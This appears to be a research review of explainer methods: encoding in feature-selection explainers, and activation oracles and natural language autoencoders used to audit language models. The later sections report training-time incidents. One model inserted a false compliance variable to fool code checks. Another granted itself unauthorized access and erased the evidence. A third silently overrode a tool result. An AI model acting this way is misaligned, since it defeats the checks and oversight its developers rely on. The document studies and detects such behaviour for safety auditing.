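To detect this kind of encoding, Puli and colleagues need a measure of what the explainer's choice reveals. Let E be 1 if the explainer selects the feature set v for an input, and 0 if it selects anything else. They prove that an explanation encodes exactly when two conditions hold together for some selections that actually occur:

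P(E = 1 | v has values a) < 1

p(answer | v has values a, E = 1) ≠ p(answer | v has values a, E = 0)

In their example, a tool that distinguishes pneumonia from a cold shows the patient's height when the full record points to pneumonia, and hair color otherwise. If the tool always diagnoses correctly and half of the patients who are 175 cm tall have pneumonia, that height alone doesn't determine whether the tool will show it, so the first condition holds. The second also holds, because among patients of that height, the tool shows height for exactly those who have pneumonia.

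If the tool instead chose between temperature and cough according to the day of the week, its choice would depend on something hidden but would reveal nothing about the illness. Puli and colleagues wouldn't count this as encoding. Oosterhuis and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which the choice must not reveal anything about unselected features. By that standard, the tool leaks if the weekday is one of the inputs. The looser definition seems sufficient for an auditor who wants to know what supports a diagnosis.

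Puli and colleagues call a test a weak detector if only non-encoding explanations can get its top score, and a strong detector if every non-encoding explanation scores above every encoding one. EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one. ROAR is neither, and neither is a test based on FRESH that cuts out the selected features instead of blanking them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) separately proves that explanations carrying less information about the model can get better ROAR scores.

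Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × average of I(E; answer | v has values a)

The mutual information, I, measures how much the explainer's choice adds to the information about the answer in the values shown. Its average is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. With the three coins, the answer is 1 with 70% probability when a = 1. A reader can also infer c from whether the explainer chose to show a, and knowing c changes that probability to 90% or 50%. The extra information is about 0.10 in natural-log units. With α = 20, the setting in all of Puli and colleagues' experiments, the encoding explanation's score falls from −0.44 to −2.48, well below the −0.69 for always showing c.

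An explanation that doesn't encode cannot have a lower STRIPE-X score than a guess based only on how common each answer is. That guess scores −0.69 when there are two equally common answers. A score below the guess's is therefore a sign of encoding, even if the auditor knows nothing about how the data arose. On the cat and dog images, the explanation that hid the color scored −0.87, while one that always showed the same animal picture scored −0.61.

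A score above the threshold doesn't prove that an explainer isn't encoding. The theorem guarantees that a large enough α exists for each pair of explanations, but weaker encoding requires a larger α. Raising α also magnifies errors in the penalty, which is estimated by a trained model. At α = 20, an error of 0.02 in the estimated information changes the score by 0.4.

Puli and colleagues also tested explanations from Llama 3, a language model, on movie reviews. Each review used one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the movie, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. The researchers asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the movie and all the words it had relied on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the movie but not the ending that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score, computed on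 its five most common selections, was −2.78.

Llama 3 had not been trained jointly with a predictor, so joint training isn't the only cause of encoding. People might well leave out the ending too, but an auditor who read only the listed words would not learn that the last sentence can reverse the verdict. The test covered one model and one artificial kind of review, and its result applies to word lists, not free-text explanations.

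### Choosing features without seeing the rest

A selector can't leak the value of a feature it hasn't read. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selection is free of leakage if and only if its probability depends only on the values it shows. Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), meets this condition by starting with every feature hidden and revealing features in steps. At each step, the selector reads only the features already revealed, then either stops or reveals more. It can't hide a feature once it has revealed it, so the final explanation contains everything the selector has read.

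With the three coins, SUWR can reveal c first for every input, then a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. It can't use the value of c to choose a and then show only a, because it has to reveal c to learn its value. It can still leave out a variable that doesn't affect the answer. If the answer depends on the product x₁x₂ and the selector finds that x₁ is 0, it can skip x₂. The reader can infer from the omission only that x₁ is 0, which the explanation already shows.

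SUWR has to choose its first feature blindly, with the same probabilities for every input. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any leak-free method that shows exactly one feature, if every combination of feature values is possible. A person explaining a photograph would look at all of it before pointing to the important part, but choosing what to show in this way can leak. SUWR also needs a forward pass of the selector for every step, so for pictures of clothing the researchers revealed nine pixels at a time to keep the number of steps down.

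On the ten-feature problem, SUWR was the only method tested whose errors stayed within what is possible without leakage. TabNet, a network with built-in feature selection, predicted the answer perfectly from two features, which can't be enough without a code. On the three synthetic datasets with a control-flow feature, SUWR always selected that feature and found at least 97% of all the relevant ones. Its predictions were also close to the best available, as measured by the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one:

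| Predictor | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given exactly the relevant features | 0.818 | 0.823 | 0.902 |
| SUWR | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.896 |
| REAL-X | 0.748 | 0.774 | 0.842 |

Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that a selector that can leak information also has more ways to overfit its training data. On the first dataset, though, 20.0% of the features SUWR chose were irrelevant.

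Showing the same features for every input is a simpler way to prevent encoding. On handwritten digits, a method that does this was almost as accurate as SUWR once both showed more than thirty pixels. On images of clothing, SUWR did better with six patches than the fixed selection with ten.

SUWR's guarantee covers its own predictions. It classified one image of trousers from two patches, and nothing outside those patches affected the result. An auditor could train SUWR to copy an existing network's outputs, but would then have a faithful account of the copy, not of the original network, which still uses the whole image.

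### Filling the gaps with ordinary values

Ellinson and colleagues object that REAL-X's predictor must learn to handle every possible subset of features. Their method, Hide&Seek, keeps joint training but removes the blanks that carry the code. In the café example, a jointly trained predictor can learn that a missing temperature means a warm day. Hide&Seek replaces a hidden temperature with one drawn at random from the data, so the predictor receives an ordinary-looking number.

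To let gradients through, it blends the real value x with the random one x̂:

z = m × x + (1 − m) × x̂

The selector outputs a mask value m between 0 and 1 for each feature, and a feature counts as important in the final explanation if m is above 0.5. The penalty on large masks grows with the square of training time. It is at a quarter of its final strength halfway through training, so the networks can learn to predict before the penalty pushes them strongly toward smaller masks.

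On the three datasets with a switch feature, Hide&Seek found 99%, 97% and 98% of the relevant features, and at most 4% of its selections were irrelevant. It selected the switch feature at a median rate of 100% over 20 runs, and the rate stayed above 99.4% when the features were correlated. A run took about 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

Hide&Seek did less well on more realistic inputs. Ellinson and colleagues took 30,000 credit card records, made age the switch feature and generated labels with the same formulas. Hide&Seek still found 87%, 96% and 87% of the relevant features, but 34%, 28% and 39% of its selections were irrelevant. An auditor could conclude that the list included most of the important columns, but also some that didn't matter.

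The theoretical guarantee assumes that the selector either keeps or replaces each feature completely, and that the replacements follow the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. Ellinson and colleagues argue that the altered inputs then look exactly like real ones, so leakage is impossible. In practice, Hide&Seek uses partial masks and draws each replacement independently of the other features. Ellinson and colleagues also tried drawing replacements from a closer approximation to the ideal distribution, but this version found only 89% of the relevant features on the third dataset.

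Partial masks can let hidden information through. Suppose a feature is either 0 or 1 and its mask is 0.4, so the explanation marks it as unimportant. The mask blends the real value with a replacement that is also 0 or 1. The result is 0 or 0.6 if the real value is 0, and 0.4 or 1 if it is 1, so the predictor can always recover the real value.

Encoding is possible even under the ideal conditions. Suppose three people vote yes or no at random, and the answer is the majority. A selector shows only the first vote, and only when it is on the winning side. Coin flips replace the hidden votes, so the altered ballots look exactly like real ones. A predictor that repeats the first vote is right in the 75% of cases where that vote is real and in half of the rest, or 87.5% overall. The first vote alone predicts the majority only 75% of the time, so the other 12.5 points come from the selector's choice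 of when to show it. This example doesn't show whether training would find such a strategy, and a test that looks for missing switch features might not reveal it.

### A selector that tries to mislead

Training against an opponent can discourage the use of a code. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) trains three networks named after roles in the theory of interactive proofs. Merlin selects features that help the predictor, Arthur, name the right class. Morgana selects features from the same input to make Arthur name the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them chose the features, and may answer "don't know".

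Suppose that pictures of boats and of islands both contain sea and sky, and that Merlin shows sea for boats and sky for islands. Morgana can then show Arthur the sky in a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to stop accepting either feature as evidence, so Merlin has to show something that occurs in only one class. Liu and colleagues' attacker puts similar pressure on text rationales, but Wäldchen and colleagues also derive a numerical guarantee from two error rates that an auditor can measure on test data:

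- Completeness: in each class, Arthur names the right class from Merlin's features with a probability of at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: in each class, Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class with a probability of at most ε_s.

The guarantee concerns precision, the chance that another input containing the same features belongs to the same class. For two classes, Merlin's average precision is at least

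1 − ε_c − (κ/α) ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) ε_s / B)

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs that contain the features Merlin uses, and κ measures a kind of correlation between features that weakens the guarantee. If ε_c is 5%, ε_s is 2%, and B, α and κ are all 1, average precision is at least 93%. Raising κ to 10 lowers the guarantee to 78%, and raising it to 50 lowers it to 44%, which is useless when the two classes are equally common.

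Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate κ with pictures of fish and fruit. One class has six pictures that each show a different fruit, and one picture of six fish. The other has six pictures that each show a single fish, and one picture of all six fruits. Each fruit appears once in each class, so no fruit is evidence for either. Yet Merlin can use fruit to signal the first class and fish to signal the second, and Morgana can exploit this only on the two pictures that show six objects. In this example, κ is 6. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on this work, repeats the warning that when κ is large, uninformative features can still give high completeness and soundness.

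Nobody can currently confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find feature sets that make κ large, even where they exist. The value of α matters to auditors in practice because a weak Morgana makes Arthur look sound. An auditor's Morgana therefore has to search at least as well as the developer's Merlin.

An experiment on census records tested whether the method can expose a deliberately hidden bias. The researchers trained a classifier to accept only men, let Merlin show one feature, and penalized it for showing sex. Without Morgana, Merlin signaled the answer by showing education for men and working hours for women. When the researchers required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide sex again, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the system could no longer discriminate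 reliably.

Marital status and relationship were removed from the records because both correlate strongly with sex. If those columns were included, Merlin could use them to communicate a person's sex. This wouldn't violate the guarantee, since the columns are informative, but an auditor would have to recognize them as stand-ins for sex.

On pairs of handwritten digits, the calculated lower bound was always below the measured precision. It was close to the precision for large selections but dropped sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the classes. The theory covers only two-class problems in which the correct class is certain. Like SUWR, it describes a classifier built for the purpose, so it applies directly only if Arthur makes the decisions the auditor is examining.

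### What the remedies depend on

REAL-X and STRIPE-X need a reliable estimate of the output given any subset of features, and SHAP-KL relies on the same kind of estimate. STRIPE-X also needs a model of the explainer's choices. Hide&Seek's ideal version needs realistic values for the hidden features given the visible ones. This is much the same problem, because anyone who could draw such values could estimate the output by running the audited network on many completed inputs and averaging the results.

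SUWR prevents leakage even without an accurate estimate, although a poor predictor would make its selections less useful. The Merlin-Arthur guarantee also avoids modeling the data, but it requires a strong opponent and a small κ.

Puli and colleagues show how a wrong estimate can mislead. In their example, the answer is 1 when exactly one of x₂ and x₃ is 1, and x₁ and x₄ are pure noise. Suppose EVAL-X's predictor has wrongly learned to predict 1 with certainty when given only x₁, and 0 with certainty when given only x₄. An explainer that shows only x₁ when the answer is 1 and only x₄ when it is 0 then gets a perfect score, although both inputs are noise. It uses the predictor's mistakes to encode the answer, even though the predictor never trained with this explainer.

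Such mistakes are easiest to find in small tables. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each subset of features and found similar scores. A table with 14 columns has 16,384 subsets, so an auditor could repeat that check. Only 3,432 of those subsets contain exactly seven columns, few enough for Morgana to try them all. For photographs or long texts, an auditor can only sample subsets. The sample should include subsets as small as the ones the explainer shows, which random masks almost never produce.

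## How are trained explainers built for large language models?

L2X and FastSHAP explain an output by highlighting parts of the input. That doesn't work for a language model's activations, because each one consists of thousands of unlabeled numbers, and an auditor would learn nothing from seeing one of them highlighted. An explainer for activations has to explain them in words, and its developers need a way to score those explanations.

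An explainer's answers are difficult to score because nobody knows what a given activation represents. Developers have found two ways around this. Activation oracles are trained only on questions whose answers developers already know from the text the model was processing. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are trained by testing whether a second network can rebuild the activation from the explainer's words.

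### Questions with known answers

Pan and colleagues introduced question answering about activations in 2024 and called it LatentQA, according to *Activation Oracles*, which builds on their work. They fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on specialized examples) using artificial conversations. In these conversations, a system prompt (the standing instructions an assistant receives before a conversation) told the assistant to talk like a pirate, for example, or to obey some constraint. Each training example pairs activations from a conversation with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and the system prompt determines the right answer. Often the activations come only from the user's message and the assistant's reply, so the explainer has to infer the instruction from its effects.

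*Activation Oracles* adds two other kinds of training data. Seven existing collections of labeled text supply yes-or-no questions, such as whether a movie review is positive or a statement is true. The other kind uses unlabeled text. The oracle receives the activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. Any text will do, so developers can make as many examples as they like.

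A prompt about three activations from layer 18 of the audited model might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The question marks after the colon are placeholders. At each one, the oracle computes an activation of its own, h, and after the oracle's second layer the program adds the audited model's activation, v:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If h is (4, −3) and v is (30, 40), their lengths are 5 and 50, so the program shrinks v to (3, 4) before adding it to h, and the result is (7, 1). This puts activations from any layer on the same scale. It also discards the length of v, so the oracle would give the same answer for an activation ten times as large. Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it, but the later team found that this made the oracle's activations grow excessively during training.

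The full training set has about a million examples. Training takes about 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 GPU-hours on a newer chip for one with 70 billion, which is little compute by the standards of language models. The oracle can read activations from fine-tuned copies of the model it was trained on, so an auditor doesn't have to train a new oracle after every update.

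The oracles matched or beat the best competing method on three of four auditing tasks. Variety in the training data helped, and using all three kinds of data gave the best results in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, the researchers trained two oracles for Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 400,000 examples each. One was trained only on questions with known answers. The other was trained on 160,000 of these questions and 240,000 examples of predicting nearby text, and it still did better on most tests.

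The answer key describes the text rather than the audited model, which is a weakness for auditing. Suppose the model misreads a sarcastic review as praise. The label is still "negative", so training rewards the oracle for answering "negative" if it can infer that from the activation. That answer would misreport how the model read the review, and auditors want to understand this kind of mistake. The model presumably understands the text in most training examples, so the correct description of the text usually matches the model's reading of it, and training can't teach the oracle to distinguish the two.

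The researchers also warn that an oracle's guesses are often wrong, and that its training does not teach it to express uncertainty. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by about 10% in either direction.

An oracle's answer also doesn't show which part of the activation it came from. Huang and colleagues at the research organization Transluce developed predictive concept decoders, which address this with what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe as a learned sparse concept bottleneck. "Sparse" means that only a few concepts from a long list can be active at once, and the decoder has to base its answer on those. If the active concepts for a passage are "Russian language" and "alcohol", and the decoder answers that the user is probably Russian, an auditor can see which concepts it used and object that alcohol is poor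 evidence of nationality.

However, the network learns the concepts without names, so somebody has to work out what each one stands for, and the concepts are only as informative as these labels. Limiting the number of concepts also does little to rule out a code, because a choice of 10 concepts from 10,000 can carry about 111 bits, compared with 41 bits for a choice of five pixels from an image of a digit.

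### Words that can rebuild the activation

Training an NLA requires no questions or reference answers. According to Anthropic, an NLA starts as three copies of the same language model. One copy stays frozen and supplies the activations. Another becomes the verbalizer, which receives a single activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The third becomes the reconstructor, which reads only those paragraphs and outputs a vector that should match the original activation.

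Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut the reconstructor off at the layer where the activation came from. It processes the description through the same number of layers as the audited model used for the original text, and a learned formula then converts its activation at the last token into a guess. If h is the real activation and ĥ is the guess, training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

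FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and h̄, and 0.15 between the activations and the guesses, the FVE is 0.7. Activations are first scaled to length 1, so NLAs also ignore length.

The reconstructor learns in the usual way, by adjusting its weights to bring each guess closer to the real activation. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it outputs words, the same obstacle that Lei and colleagues faced with their selector for beer reviews. The solution is also similar. The verbalizer tries several descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with lower reconstruction error more likely. Suppose four descriptions of one activation lead to errors of 0.10, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.20.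 The average is 0.15, so the update makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely. Comparing descriptions of the same activation adjusts for how hard that activation is to describe, much as INVASE's baseline network adjusts for hard inputs.

This procedure fails if the verbalizer starts as a plain copy of the audited model, because the copy has never received an activation where it expects a word, and it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. One passage about a Korean political purge stopped partway through a title, at "Annals of the Jos", and the summary included the need to complete the dynasty's name. The verbalizer learns to write such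 summaries from the activation at the point where the text stops, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

Opus 4.5 writes its summaries from the text alone, without receiving the activation, so they are guesses about what another model might be computing. The researchers concede that this introduces unknown biases. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever improves the reconstruction, but finished NLAs still keep the summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold topic headings. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of drift, helps keep the text readable. The warm start also matters for readability, because some early runs without it ended in garbled text even as the FVE rose.

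The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the score by roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. That is more than six times the GPU-hours used to train an oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model, even without counting the NLA's warm start.

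### What the reconstruction score leaves out

FVE weights each piece of information by how much it moves the activation vector, which may have little to do with how much it matters. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that a description captures 70% of the model's thoughts. If a plan to deceive the user accounts for 1% of the variance in an activation, omitting the plan from the description lowers the FVE by at most 0.01. Training then gives the explainer little reward for mentioning the plan when the topic and style of the text account for far more of the variance.

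Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found signs of this effect. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them repeatedly during training. Scores on every test improved sharply in the first 100 steps. By step 500, reconstruction was still improving, but two scores had fallen. One measured how often the text mentioned a plausible method for a math problem that the model had solved without writing out any steps. The other measured how well the text indicated when an old book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace such information with details that improve reconstruction more. This explanation fits the pattern well, since too little training could not explain a decline.

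The original verbalizer reads one layer at one position, although the relevant information may lie elsewhere. In six models with a secret word, for instance, an ordinary NLA named the word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it had trained on. Bazzani and Mossing instead gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers, plus a learned blend of the activations at earlier positions. The reconstructor still has to rebuild only one layer, so training rewards the verbalizer for reporting information from the other layers only if it helps rebuild that one.

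Another change rewards accuracy directly. For a final 50 steps of training, a language model judges the description, and the verbalizer is rewarded for verifiably true claims and penalized for verifiably false ones. When the researchers used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, which avoided penalties but made them less useful to an auditor. Using it only briefly made the checkable claims considerably more accurate, but the judge can't do the same for claims that nobody can check.

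The other big constraint is computation. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical at roughly that scale, and many real transcripts are longer. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of up to 256 neighboring activations instead. Averaging works better when the information is spread across many positions. A secret word that showed up mainly at the start of the assistant's reply became harder to recover as the window grew. But signs that the model had invented a fact appeared throughout the invented passage, so wider windows helped until they extended beyond it.

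### Which older explainers do these tools resemble?

The papers on oracles and NLAs describe them as ways to read activations and don't compare them with L2X or FastSHAP. The comparison in this table is this report's own, and it shows which of the old problems to expect in oracles and NLAs.

| Explainer | What it receives | What message it sends | What scores the message | Does the scorer train with the explainer? |
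|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | The whole input | A few selected features | A predictor that tries to match the audited network's output | Yes |
| FastSHAP | The whole input | A credit for every feature | A surrogate's outputs on partly hidden inputs | No, the surrogate is finished first |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words | Answers known in advance | No, the answers are fixed |
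| Concept decoder | Activations and a question | A few active concepts | A network that answers the question from those concepts | Yes |
| NLA | One activation | A few paragraphs of text | A reconstructor that tries to rebuild the activation | Yes |

Activation oracles are closer to FastSHAP, because both are scored by fixed standards and so cannot develop a private code with the scorer. But FastSHAP's targets come from the audited network's behavior, through the surrogate, while most of an oracle's targets come from facts about the text.

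NLAs are closer to L2X. In both, the explainer sends a message to a partner network that learns to interpret it, and both networks score well whenever the partner succeeds, even if a person would read the message differently. This arrangement let L2X encode a digit with one background pixel.

Unlike L2X's predictor, which only has to output a label such as one of ten digits, an NLA's reconstructor has to output thousands of numbers, so a one-word signal can't earn a high score. A pixel that L2X highlights has the value shown, even if its position also signals something to the predictor, but a sentence about an activation can be false. An NLA also starts from readable English, whereas L2X's selector starts with no conventions for what its selections mean.

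The two scores also measure different things. L2X's predictor is trained to match the audited network's output. The other score evaluates a description of an activation, which is an intermediate result and can contain information that the model never uses. Even a perfect description would not show whether the information described affected what the model did next.

### Changing the description to change the behavior

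Auditors can use the reconstructor to test for such an effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one vector from the other, and added a scaled copy of the difference to the model's own activation at that point.

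When the added vector was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled. This is decent evidence that the activation influences the rhyme, but weaker evidence of a plan, because the edited text contained the word "mouse" and the vector might make that word more likely wherever it is added.

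A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did. The edit contains no numbers, so the effect can't come from promoting a particular word. However, the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

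### From a Russian reply to faulty training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, a user mentioned vodka in an English message and got a reply in Russian. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the trigger. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian at positions before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

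They then examined five transcripts, each switching to a different language: Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The NLA was therefore not merely mentioning foreign languages at random.

The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a foreigner writing in English. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found data that matched.

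This is the best of the published cases because anyone with access to the training data can read the faulty examples, so the conclusion doesn't depend on trusting the NLA. How much the NLA contributed is less clear. An engineer who saw English prompts getting Russian replies might have searched for mismatched languages anyway, and no second team attempted the investigation without the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a question-answering tool would have been less useful here because they wouldn't have known what to ask. Asking such a tool whether the model represented the user as Russian would also have suggested the answer.

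### The answer that ignored the calculator

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer.

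The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each of a model's internal features contributes to an output. The graphs showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. They also showed that the final answer drew on both the early result and the tool's output, but more on the early result.

Some of the descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model stated its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the conflict without planning to mislead anyone. That reading is reasonable, but the graphs corroborate only the arithmetic. No independent evidence supports the part about deception, which an auditor would care about most.

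### The variable that did nothing

The best-known case concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release and made available to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In one training task, the model was told not to use macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script.

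The variable had no function in the program. In *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov quotes Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), which shows that the verbalizer's text for that moment included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The text also mentioned what a grader was likely to check. The model's written reasoning contained nothing similar.

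An attentive reader could have caught the false variable from the script alone. The NLA's explanation added a motive, which gave a reason to look for the same thing elsewhere. The motive is plausible, since it is hard to think of an innocent use for a variable that falsely declares compliance. For the same reason, though, a verbalizer that had inferred from the activation what the code looked like could have guessed the motive. The experiment with rewarded even numbers offers some indirect support for the NLA's explanation, since it found that a different Claude model could respond to a reward it never mentioned.

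The incident happened during training, not in the finished product. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that, according to Anthropic, nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, but reckless and deceptive behavior does not seem to be completely absent from the final model.

### Routine use

These tools have moved quickly into ordinary safety testing. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic described experimenting with activation oracles as practical tools, alongside attribution graphs and other methods. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs are now common in audits before a model's release, and that they were also useful while Claude Opus 4.8 was still in training. The NLAs' descriptions pointed to episodes in which the model seemed to be considering how a grader would judge its work, although neither the prompt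 nor its output mentioned grading.

In another reported case, an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to give itself access rights it wasn't supposed to have, then removed the evidence. The NLA's text described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection, and parts of the exploit as deliberately designed to look innocuous. As with the variable, the actions were already suspicious, and the NLA added an account of their purpose.

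Auditors investigating a single incident can use a slow and expensive tool because they already know which transcript to examine and can follow up with other methods. Monitoring is harder because someone has to decide which of a vast number of activations to describe and which descriptions a person should review. When Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026, it considered them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

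By December, the need for tools that translate activations into text had grown. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how much auditors can learn from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning. Models had also attacked real computer systems, and investigators wanted to know why. Anthropic now uses these tools in its production monitors, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

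## Do the descriptions state truths, or only identify the activation?

An NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code, as L2X's selector and predictor did. Even without a code, the reconstructor could rebuild the activation from a description whose claims are mostly false. There is fairly good evidence against the first problem, at least for codes in the wording, and a lot of evidence for the second.

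### Is there a code in the wording?

Some early runs without a warm start produced garbled text, which is easy to spot, but fluent text could hide a code in the order of its paragraphs or its choice of synonyms. To look for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered finished descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French each lowered the FVE only a little, and the drops did not grow during training.

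Rewriting the description to be coherent, which meant removing contradictory claims, also lowered the FVE substantially, as did cutting the description to two or three sentences. Both changes discard information, so the FVE should fall even if there is no code. But contradictory claims help the reconstructor, which is a little awkward because at least one claim in each contradictory pair must be false.

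Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A language model from outside the pair reworded descriptions from 60 conversations while keeping their claims. The median rewording moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. Denamganaï infers that any convention the pair shares concerns word order rather than word choice. But shuffling also destroys much of a description's ordinary meaning, so the result can be explained without a convention.

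About 5% of the rewordings moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, even though a judge model rated their meaning as unchanged. These rewordings could not be identified by reading them. The rewording model also belongs to the same Qwen family as the NLA, so the test could miss patterns of phrasing that both inherited.

These tests make it unlikely that the NLAs depend heavily on synonyms, layout or the order of paragraphs. But they cannot exclude a code in which the claims themselves serve as signals, whether or not they are true. Suppose a verbalizer mentions a lawyer's letter whenever the text is angry, even if the text contains no letter. A paraphrase would mention correspondence from an attorney, and a French translation would mention *une lettre d'avocat*. The reconstructor could still infer anger from either one, but a reader would wrongly conclude that an angry text with no letter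 contained one.

### Codes made of false claims

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for such codes in small models that read artificial stories and marketplace scenes. Each text fills a few slots in a fixed template, so the true content of every activation is known. Dingeto changed one claim at a time in the descriptions and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. If it did, the claim was "grounded", meaning the reconstructor relied on it. A false claim that is grounded helps the reconstructor but misleads the reader.

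Such claims appeared in all five runs of standard training. In the affected slots, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points. One code used a slot that the model had not yet reached in the text, so the activation could not have contained the slot's value. Training the pairs on correct descriptions first did not prevent such claims.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the pair's output, much as EVAL-X replaces an explainer's own predictor. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't just due to a worse reconstructor. A third reconstructor, trained on differently worded templates that shared only the slot words, gave similar results. The code was therefore in the slot words, and a paraphrase that kept them would have left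 it intact.

These toy models had only a few facts to report, while an activation in a large model contains far more. The experiment shows that codes can form in ordinary-looking sentences. This is a reason to repeat the swap on large NLAs, but it is not evidence that those NLAs use such codes.

Dingeto found that descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 for reconstruction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. This figure is too low because the method is insensitive. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But even if the audit missed 72% of the grounded claims, the corrected figure would be under 8%.

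Paraphrasing these descriptions did little damage to the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of the text. A simple classifier reading the activations directly recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the gist, so many of the details were probably missing from the activation. A verbalizer that includes specifics anyway has to make some of them up.

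### How often the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this confabulation by having Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into claims about the input text and check each one. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about named people, places or works, and 24% of those about details.

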